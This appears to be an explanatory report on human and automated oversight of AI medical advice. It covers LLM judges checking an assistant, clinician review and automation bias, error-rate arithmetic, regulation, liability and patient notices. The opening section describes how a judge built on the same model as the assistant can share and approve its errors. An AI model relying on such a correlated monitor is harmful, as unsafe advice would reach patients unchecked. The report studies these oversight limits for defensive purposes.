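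Both the assistant and the judge ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may share mistakes. If the model wrongly classes a medicine as safe before surgery, it could give that advice as the assistant and then approve it as the judge. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026) warn of this risk in *Artificial Authority*, a review of automated judges in healthcare. Collaco and colleagues raise it too, and add that the two systems may have drawn on overlapping clinical evidence. The judge still caught 90% of the errors. But the researchers did not test a judge built on a different model, so we don't know how many of the 35 misses came from mistakes the two systems shared.

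Using several different models might help. Genovese and colleagues describe an experiment in which a panel of smaller models agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did (a kappa of 0.906 against 0.841 on one set of trivia questions). In another study they review, a single well-instructed judge graded summaries of medical records better than a panel did. All these models are now old. A panel reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because different models can make the same mistakes, as the triage tests on nurse conversations showed.

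Omissions may be harder for a judge to detect than false statements. In a test by Genovese and colleagues, five older open models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, they matched the clinicians' labels 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% on whether it left something out and 70.0% on how much harm it could do. The Mayo judge was often stricter than physicians about incomplete answers, so newer models with a clear rubric may do better. Neither result covers a fact the patient never mentioned, such as a recent birth. A judge and a physician who read the same text could both miss it, and their agreement would count as a success.

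The Mayo study was retrospective, so the judge did not affect any patient's care. The study recommends using such a judge to decide which answers physicians read. In this sample, physicians would read the 372 answers that the judge rejected instead of all 1,285, or 71% fewer, and would have the chance to correct 322 of the 357 errors. The 1,285 exchanges came from only 112 patients at one health system, so another hospital could see quite different figures.

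Physicians should also read some of the answers that the judge passed, to find errors the two systems share. About 3.8% of the passed answers in this study were wrong, so a random sample of 75 would have a 95% chance of including at least one wrong answer. With the rejected answers included, physicians would read 447 answers, still only about a third of the total. If the assistant improved until only one passed answer in 1,000 was wrong, the sample would have to grow to nearly 3,000 for the same chance, and the judge would no longer reduce the physicians' reading.

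## How well clinicians catch and correct AI errors

Clinicians reviewing AI answers miss errors and sometimes make a correct answer worse, although the staged-release example assumed they do neither. Whether their review lowers the error rate depends on how often each happens and how accurate the model was to begin with.

### The arithmetic of review

error after review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

Here *p* is the model's error rate, *d* is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the reviewer spoils. If the draft for the woman with the headache discusses only ibuprofen, a reviewer who adds a warning about her recent birth raises *d*. If the draft tells her to get her blood pressure measured tonight, a reviewer who cuts that advice as alarmist raises *f*.

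The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers if reviewers correct half the errors and spoil 1% of the right answers.

| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 100 | 8 | 10.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 9.5 | 3.45% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 9.9 | 1.49% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.05% |

As a model improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. Review introduces as many errors as it corrects when the model's error rate, *p*, equals *f* / (*f* + *d*), which is just under 2% here. Above that rate, review reduces the total number of errors, but below it, review adds errors even if the clinician performs equally well. A hospital that justified review with last year's model therefore has to check whether the justification still holds for this year's.

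The reviewer may also catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves, because the remaining errors are probably harder to spot and someone who has read a hundred good drafts may read the next one less carefully. If *d* falls to 20%, the break-even error rate rises to 4.8%. But if a corrected error would have done ten times as much harm as a spoiled answer does, review does more good than harm at any error rate above 0.2%.

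### How often the models are wrong

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed estimate of *p* for harmful advice in *First, do NOHARM*. They took 100 questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, changed details that could identify the patients, and added ten variations of each. Three physicians rated the benefit and harm of every plausible action, about 42 per case. An answer could fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out an important one, and an error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe.

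In the latest version, with tests from spring 2026, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across 20 recent models and four clinical tools that search medical sources. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. In one case, a cancer patient had reacted severely to an infusion and wanted to continue the drug. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring the patient urgently to an allergist, while Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed giving the drug more slowly with preventive medicines.

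Most of the severe errors were less visible than that, since more than 80% were omissions. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer from a trusted system looks just like a complete one. Reviewers catch omissions less easily than wrong statements, which lowers *d*.

These percentages do not show how many patients would be harmed. The automatic grader was strict and often scored an action as omitted when the answer implied it but did not state it. The cases were also difficult enough for a doctor to ask a specialist. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which models that are now old gave unsafe replies to 5% to 13% of 222 questions from patients. The Mayo Clinic's surgical assistant had an error rate of 28%, under a broader definition of error. All these rates are above the 2% break-even point in the example, although the best tools in NOHARM are only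 just above it.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when the evidence or one's own judgement should overrule it. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a direct test by Biro and colleagues (2025), who gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed any given faulty draft, and only one fixed all four.

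That puts *d* at about a third. At that rate, review would cut a 5% error rate only to 4.3% if reviewers also introduced errors into 1% of correct answers. More than a fifth of the drafts in this test contained an error, yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. Physicians might take more care with real patients, but they would also have a full inbox of messages to answer.

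Training clinicians to use AI does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

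The physicians given faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If these figures cover all six cases, and the two groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, the physicians given faulty recommendations were right in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice. That is much better than a third, but still a large drop, given that they were free to ignore the advice.

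KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted. Those physicians had ChatGPT's unaltered advice. The 14-point difference therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot show how the physicians would have done without AI. The paper also describes a trial in which AI training raised diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 points. Training may help physicians benefit more from a model but still leave them vulnerable to its mistakes.

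Experience partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 80% when the suggestion was right to 20% when it was wrong among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

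These estimates of *d* range from 20% to about 62%, probably in part because some outputs are easier for clinicians to check than others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Written cases like those in the Pakistani trial include the relevant facts. A doctor checking a portal reply may have to open the chart, and the missing fact may not be there either. For errors that are this hard to check, *d* is probably near the bottom of the range.

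### How often reviewers spoil a right answer

Few studies report *f*, the share of AI errors that clinicians correct. *Who Goes First?* (2022) does, although its participants were veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays. On the findings where experts should disagree least, participants who saw the AI's output from the start were right in 62% of the cases the AI got wrong, and wrong in 4% of the cases it got right.

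| Source of the figures | d | f | Review helps if the model's error rate is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 50% | 1% | 2.0% |
| Biro simulation, with *f* assumed | 33% | 1% | 2.9% |
| *Who Goes First?* | 62% | 4% | 6.1% |

Small changes in *f* matter a lot because a good model gives far more right answers than wrong ones. Across all findings, the AI alone was right 94% of the time, and participants with its help were right 91% of the time. The participants had more false alarms than the AI (8% against 6%) but may have missed slightly fewer real findings (16% against 18%), so someone who cares mostly about misses could still prefer the participants' readings.

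Trials that compare AI alone with clinicians using AI show only the net effect of the clinicians' involvement. If the clinicians score lower than the model, they lost more correct answers than they gained by fixing its errors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, in which those with access to a model had a median score of 76% and those without it had 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with AI did not clearly outperform AI alone in two later trials either.

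In a newer trial by the NOHARM team, 101 US physicians each wrote management plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they chose. AI access improved their plans, but physicians who used it still scored below many AI systems alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages with the model per case on average, and often left its good recommendations out of their plans. If they had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, their plans would have outscored both what they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's own answers. The physicians therefore contributed useful recommendations that the model had missed, but these improved their plans less than ignoring its advice hurt them.

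These trials probably overstate *f* for a service where clinicians approve drafts. Their physicians wrote their own plans, so the model's advice affected a plan only if the physician added it. A reviewer in a patient portal starts from the draft, so its sentences, correct or not, stay unless the reviewer changes them. Reviewers can still spoil correct content, as in g-AMIE, where their edits worsened more lists of diagnoses than they improved. None of these studies counted how often clinicians spoil a correct reply to a patient, so the error rate at which portal review stops helping is unknown.

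### The Kyoto trial of reviewed drafts

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Kyoto University Hospital in which physicians' review clearly improved AI drafts. The trial covered paperwork, not advice to patients. Seventeen physicians in the eye department wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for each of six simulated patients. Eight edited drafts from a tool running on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small model, and nine filled in matching templates themselves. Specialists then rated the documents, including the unedited drafts, from 0 to 10.

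| | Draft edited by a clinician | Clinician alone | Unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary, quality | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter, quality | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The formula would predict a benefit here, because the drafts were weak and the physicians could check them against the whole record. In the main analysis, the advantage over clinicians working alone was statistically significant for the letters but not for the summaries. Editing took 59 seconds less than writing for a summary and 53 seconds more for a letter, a net saving of about six seconds for a patient who needs both, but neither difference was significant.

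Only one specialist rated each case, and the raters often guessed correctly which group had written a document. The hospital department had also helped develop the tool. A stronger model would have left the physicians less to improve, so the gain of two to three points over the unedited drafts is weak evidence of how much physician review improves drafts from current models.

### Helping reviewers catch more

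One proposed remedy is for clinicians to record their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, participants who did this were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 62%, and 94% of the time when the AI was right, down from 96%. They relied less on the AI whether it was right or wrong. At these rates, answering first reduces total errors only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and the four-point gain is within the margin of error.

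*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether the AI or the clinician should give an opinion first. The trial involved 70 clinicians and a system that compared the two opinions and commented on the differences. According to a summary of the trial, accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with the usual resources. The order made little difference to accuracy, but it changed the AI's output. The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that all three of the clinician's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's output in 48% of sampled cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did, even though the AI had instructions to reason independently. This is another reason to record the two opinions separately before sharing either.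 For patient messages, however, a clinician who writes a full answer first saves no time.

Better evidence supports marking doubtful output. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training saw ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score and a coloured light based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

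Using other models to check an answer avoids relying on a model's confidence in its own work. But the researchers wrote the errors themselves, and other models may spot these more easily than errors that models naturally share. The lights also applied to a whole recommendation, while a portal reply would need marks on individual sentences. Even those marks would not flag the problem in the ibuprofen draft, because it has a missing sentence and no doubtful ones.

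Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help clinicians judge AI advice. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians reading radiology cases were 12.2 points more accurate with GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, which they could check, than with no model. GPT-4's standard output improved accuracy by only 5.0 points. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

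A service could also plant errors in the queue to keep reviewers alert, but none of these trials tested whether that works. They planted errors only to measure how many clinicians would miss. The Biro result suggests that errors alone do not make people careful, since physicians missed most of them even when more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. Telling reviewers immediately what they had missed might work better. Planted errors would also let a service measure its own *d*, and about 100 would give an estimate within ten percentage points. The software would have to block any planted error that a reviewer approved. Reviewers who expect planted errors might also start changing good answers, so the service would need to measure *f* at the same time.

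### When the AI checks the clinician

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, an AI tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' work, rather than the reverse. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, make the decisions while the tool reads their notes in the background. Clinicians had used an earlier version in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the signals: green if the tool finds no problem, yellow for a small one and red for a critical one. In one visit, a yellow alert about a fast heart rate led a clinical officer to listen to the chest of a baby who seemed to have a cold. The officer heard a murmur, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

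The formula still applies, but *p* is now the clinician's error rate, *d* is the share of those errors that an alert corrects, and *f* is the share of sound decisions that an alert turns into errors. An AI that raises no alert in most cases has few chances to cause errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool.

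A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and followed more than 9,000 of their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the result is compatible with no effect. The adjusted figure is the better one because the two groups had very different numbers of patients at some clinics. NPR reports the 23% as a decrease in failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. A co-author told NPR that a conclusive trial would need about 139,000 people.

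The tool improved the care documented in the notes, as judged by experts. Clinicians with AI had 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and the increase was similar for an appropriate treatment plan. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost four cents per patient.

A panel also examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. As in the NOHARM trial, clinicians seem to have lost more by disregarding good advice than by following bad advice. Reviewers who accept a faulty draft and clinicians who dismiss a sound alert both leave the existing text as it is.

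Penda's design suits a clinic where a professional already sees every patient. It cannot help someone who asks a public chatbot, because there is no clinician's decision to check.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer's ability to catch errors comes largely from years of answering medical questions without help. Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode this ability. They cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after Polish clinics began using AI to find growths. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may have contributed to the drop. Spotting growths on a screen is also a different skill from noticing what a patient has left out, and there seems to be no comparable evidence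 on the latter.

Clinicians may also learn from AI. In Penda's 2025 study, clinicians who used the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or just to write notes that don't trigger alerts. The tool gave feedback only after clinicians had begun their own work, which gives them more practice than approving a finished draft.

If reviewing erodes clinicians' skill, *d* would fall while models improve, and both changes would make review less valuable. A service could have its clinicians answer a small share of questions from scratch, which would keep them in practice and show how often they make mistakes without AI.

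### The case for a human check and the case against it

One argument for keeping the human check is that published error rates are still mostly above the break-even point. Another is that preventing one severe error may justify several slightly worse answers. Physicians also contributed sound recommendations that GPT-5.4 had missed, so a better way of combining the two could outperform either alone. The trials in which AI alone did best used cases that a doctor had already written up. In ordinary use, patients leave facts out, and a clinician can phone them, examine them or recognise that their account does not make sense. A new service's error rate is also unknown until someone has reviewed its answers.

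One argument against clinician review is that clinicians with AI scored below AI alone in some trials. Review also takes time. At three minutes an answer, reviewing 1,000 answers takes 50 hours. With a 5% error rate and the figures from the first example, that removes 15.5 errors, or about one for every three hours of work. With a 1% error rate, the same 50 hours add about five errors. Patients also have to wait for their answers, which carries risks. In NOHARM, doing nothing had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model tested.

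A second model might do some of the reviewing instead. Wu and colleagues found that having one model revise another's answer could reduce harm, but only if the final reviewer was strong. Reviewing a different model's answer beat self-review by 2.6 points on average.

Both sides can be right about different questions. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions are routine and the model gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the other 100 are difficult and the model gets 15% of them wrong. Reviewers again correct half the errors and change 1% of the right answers to wrong ones.

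| What clinicians review | Errors that reach patients | Clinician time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 | None |
| All 1,000 answers | 19.6 | 50 hours |
| The 100 difficult answers | 12.9 | 5 hours |

Reviewing every answer doesn't reduce the total number of errors here, because clinicians introduce as many errors into routine answers as they correct overall. Reviewing only the difficult answers removes a third of the errors in a tenth of the time. But the service has to identify which answers are difficult, and the answer to the woman's question about ibuprofen would probably be among the 900 routine ones that go unreviewed.

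## Who answers for the advice

Suppose the ibuprofen answer goes out unreviewed and the woman with the headache has a seizure the next night. Her family will want to know who is responsible, meaning who decided that she could get this reply, who has to explain that decision, and who pays for the harm. These may be three different parties. For example, a hospital's insurer might pay for a nurse's decision to send a draft that only the software company can explain.

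### The same reply sent three ways

| Arrangement | Who decided | Who must explain | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public chatbot answers alone | The developer, which set how the system handles headaches, and the woman, who stayed at home | No clinician; the developer, if a court or regulator demands it | The woman, unless she wins a claim against the developer |
| A clinician signs the draft | The clinician | The clinician, to her and to the licensing board | Usually the clinician's or the employer's insurer |
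| A clinic's system answers and a clinician audits later | Whoever at the clinic chose to release such replies unreviewed | The clinic, probably through its medical director | Probably the clinic's insurer, perhaps with the developer |

Responsibility is clearest when a clinician signs the advice. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) restates that only a licensed human may practise medicine in the state, and that physicians who use AI still owe patients the standard of care, meaning the skill and care that reasonably careful physicians would use in the same circumstances. A physician may work from written messages, without a live conversation, if that meets the standard. A lawsuit over the headache would probably depend on whether a careful physician would have asked about a recent birth. The physician could point out that the woman never mentioned it, but physicians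 are responsible for taking a history.

With the public chatbot, she would generally have to show that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused the seizure. That would be hard to prove if the chatbot gave correct advice about ibuprofen and told her to see a doctor if she was worried. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* notes that the law on liability for AI's role in care decisions is not yet fully settled.

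If clinicians audit answers only after release, the auditor bears little responsibility for harm to a woman who asked about a headache soon after giving birth, and may never have opened her case. The decision that harmed her came months earlier, when someone at the clinic chose to stop reviewing headache questions before answers were released, perhaps after 300 cases without a problem. Her lawyer would want to see how many of those cases involved women who had just given birth.

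### What regulators require of the software

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Its design and instructions must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

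None of these rules apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by then generally stays exempt until its design changes significantly. A general chatbot that its maker does not offer for medical purposes may fall outside both groups. The statement in *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025) that the Act classifies medical AI as high-risk is therefore too broad for many of the answers people get.

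Even the 2028 date is uncertain for medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed moving them from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where Article 14 does not apply directly (LexisNexis, *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden*, 2025). The July 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. It also allows the Commission to limit Article 14 and other requirements for products whose own safety law gives equal protection.

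The Act puts the duty to counter automation bias mainly on the developer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A developer can put a warning about over-reliance on the review screen, but the hospital decides how many drafts a nurse has to clear in a morning. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, although the article sets no minimum.

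In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's final guidance from January 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains the criteria, two of which concern the clinician. The software must be intended to support a health professional, and that professional must be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. A tool that drafts replies for nurses might meet these criteria. A chatbot that gives the woman the same advice directly does not qualify, because it isn't supporting a health professional. The FDA notes that its device policies still cover patient software that meets the definition of a device.

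The FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when judging whether a professional can review the output rather than just see it, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The software should also show the professional relevant facts about the patient and what remains unknown, according to a second analysis in the same publication. For the ibuprofen draft, that would include whether the patient has recently given birth.

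The 2026 guidance is also more relaxed in one respect. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, reports that under certain conditions the FDA will not enforce device requirements against software that offers a single clinically appropriate recommendation. This could matter for drafted replies, which usually offer one course of action. But the exemption concerns the software's purpose and design, so a tool could meet the FDA's conditions even if nobody at the hospital using it has time to open the sources.

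### Utah's named prescriber

Utah's prescription-renewal programme has gone further than most in assigning responsibility by contract. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, was the first company to take part. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state had also approved pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI by October 2026.

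The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system. It leaves injured patients free to pursue any legal remedy against the company and requires Doctronic to protect the state offices involved from claims that arise from the company's work.

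The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes further terms for the pilots. Every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence. Companies must either buy malpractice insurance that covers AI-related risks or self-insure, and they may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their user terms. A harmed patient therefore has a named physician to pursue and a source of compensation.

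The same page says the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the contract as signed. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce several rules, including some on unprofessional conduct, against a provider who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. An injured patient could still sue that physician, but the state would not act against the physician's licence under those rules. The office has since amended parts of the agreement, and the promise probably never covered physicians who review renewals themselves, since they are not only the named prescriber.

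In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to the pilot in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the letter strongly recommended suspending the programme immediately. The department refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. That is a good reason to continue the first stage of the pilot, but not the later ones, in which the system can send renewals before any physician has seen them.

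Ibuprofen is on Doctronic's original list of approved drugs, so the woman's renewal request in the earlier example could go through this programme. The system has to ask about new medical events, but if it misses the birth during one of the later stages, the pharmacy will have a prescription with the name of a physician who may never have seen her request.

### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly take the blame for its failures, even with little control over what it did, and so protect the system and the organisation behind it.

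A medical service can create this position by setting a quota. If one clinician has to approve 1,000 replies in an eight-hour shift, each gets about 29 seconds. Reading a 150-word reply at 250 words a minute takes 36 seconds, and the clinician also needs time to open the chart and consider what the patient left out. The clinician's signature is then not evidence that anyone checked the advice. When the woman has her seizure, the hospital can still blame the person who approved the message, although a manager set the quota and a developer built a form with no question about childbirth.

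The reply to this objection is that patients need a person to hold responsible. If a named professional is responsible, the woman can question that person, report them to a licensing board or sue them, and they usually have insurance. Otherwise she may face a company that can blame the model, the hospital or her own incomplete question. Clinicians with a licence at stake also have a reason to refuse to sign what they cannot check. If enough of them refuse, the hospital has to hire more reviewers or stop describing the messages as reviewed.

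Both arguments have merit, and separating payment from blame reduces the conflict between them. The woman needs compensation, and it makes little difference to her whether a physician's insurer or the company's pays. Utah's insurance requirement could work just as well without a physician's name on the prescription. Professional discipline, however, is meant to change behaviour, so it makes sense only for people who could have acted differently. A nurse who had ten minutes and the delivery date on the screen could have done so, but one with 29 seconds and no chart could only have refused the work, which is a lot to ask of an employee.

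A California bill, AB 1979, which was still a bill in August 2026, would put some of this duty on employers. As the Medical Board of California describes the July 2026 version, clinics and hospitals would have to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals who use decision-support software can still exercise independent judgement. An impossible quota would be difficult to defend under that rule. They also could not use AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence. The California Nurses Association sponsored the bill. The state hospital association and Kaiser Permanente opposed it unless amended, and Epic, which sells the reply-drafting tool described earlier, also opposed it.

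### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Juries might not assign responsibility according to who had control. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an online experiment in which about 2,000 US adults judged whether a physician's treatment decision was reasonable after it had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who followed its advice more favorably than those who rejected it. When the AI had recommended unusual care, physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care had no similar advantage.

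In a 2025 randomised experiment by Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, participants considered cases in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too. But the radiologist was not clearly better off when the AI had also missed it than when no AI was used.

If messages work the same way, a nurse who approves the ibuprofen draft gets little legal protection from the model having also missed the birth. A nurse who downgrades a case the model rated urgent takes a much greater legal risk. A nervous reviewer therefore has a reason to accept every urgent rating, including the many false alarms, which send patients to the hospital unnecessarily.

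Participants in both experiments read short descriptions, without the expert witnesses or group deliberation of a real trial. The cases also concerned treatment choices and scans, where an AI gives a definite recommendation or finding. Jurors could react quite differently to a reply that omitted a relevant question.

### Records that would show a real review

To tell a careful reviewer from someone who just clicked "approve", a court or auditor needs more than the approved message. A service could keep four things for each case:

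| Record | What it could show about the woman's case |
|---|---|
| What the reviewer saw, including chart pages opened and questions not asked | Whether the delivery date was on the screen, one click away or missing |
| How long the reviewer had the case open | Whether there was time to read the draft and the chart |
| The draft and the sent message, side by side | Whether the reviewer added a warning or removed one |
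| The reason for a change or an override | Whether the reviewer considered urgent care and rejected it |

These records could protect clinicians as well as incriminate them. If the log shows that the hospital had the delivery on file but the software never displayed it, the fault lies mostly with whoever connected the two systems. If it shows that the reviewer opened the delivery note and still sent the draft, the reviewer would need to explain why. A file that records only a name and a time of approval can't support either conclusion.

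Software can log most of this without taking any clinician time, but reviewers have to type their reasons themselves. If each reason takes 15 seconds, typing one for each of 1,000 replies takes more than four hours, while typing one only for the 200 replies that the reviewer changes takes 50 minutes. If reviewers explain only their changes, the service has no stated reason for the other 800 replies and has to rely on the viewing record and the time.

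Utah already requires part of this. Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the contract, commits the company to logging every decision point in the AI system. The company must also send the state monthly reports on how many renewals the system approved and refused, how often physicians agreed with it, and what users complained about, along with excerpts from a random sample of cases. These requirements do not include how long physicians spent on each review. Without that, a high agreement rate is weak evidence of safety, because the physicians could have spent only five seconds on each case.

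Review time is a rough measure. A case can stay open while the reviewer is at lunch, and the software may not record a phone call to the patient. Managers could also use the times to push slow reviewers to work faster, which would defeat the purpose. Very short times are more informative than long ones, since nobody can read a 150-word reply and a chart in five seconds.

### What patients are told

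California's AB 3030 covers health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information. The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) quotes its two requirements, a disclaimer that AI generated the message and clear instructions for reaching a human. Fox Rothschild's *Generative AI and California Health Care Facilities* (2024) explains that the disclaimer must appear at the beginning of an email and throughout an online chat. In an audio message, it must come at both the start and the end.

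*California AB 3030* (2024) does not require the notice on a message that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. The woman would see the notice if the clinic's system answered alone. She should also see it if the clinic only audited replies later, since nobody would have read hers before it went out. If a nurse approved the same text, the clinic could leave the notice out. The law doesn't cover a public chatbot unless one of the listed health providers uses it to write to patients.

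The exemption is reasonable if a clinician actually reviews the draft. A clinician who has checked and adopted a draft is answerable for it, much as for a letter that an assistant typed, and clinics have a reason to have someone read the messages if doing so lets them drop the notice. But the patient cannot see how careful the review was. In the simulation described earlier, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and patients would have received those replies without any sign that software wrote them. The exemption applies even when a clinic rushes its reviewers.

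Utah's contract goes further by requiring that users be told certain things before the system handles a renewal request. These are the company's name and contact details, that they are talking to generative AI, how the company will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. Users must acknowledge this before continuing. Doctronic also promises in its proposal that pharmacists will see that a renewal came from an AI system, which gives another professional a reason to check it.

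These notices tell patients where a message came from but don't help them judge whether it fits their case. The woman probably knows she is talking to a chatbot, but she doesn't know that her recent delivery matters. A clinic could name the reviewer and state what the advice assumes, for example: "AI drafted this reply and a nurse, Ana Ruiz, reviewed it. It assumes you have not been pregnant in the past year." The woman could then correct that assumption even if the nurse had missed it.
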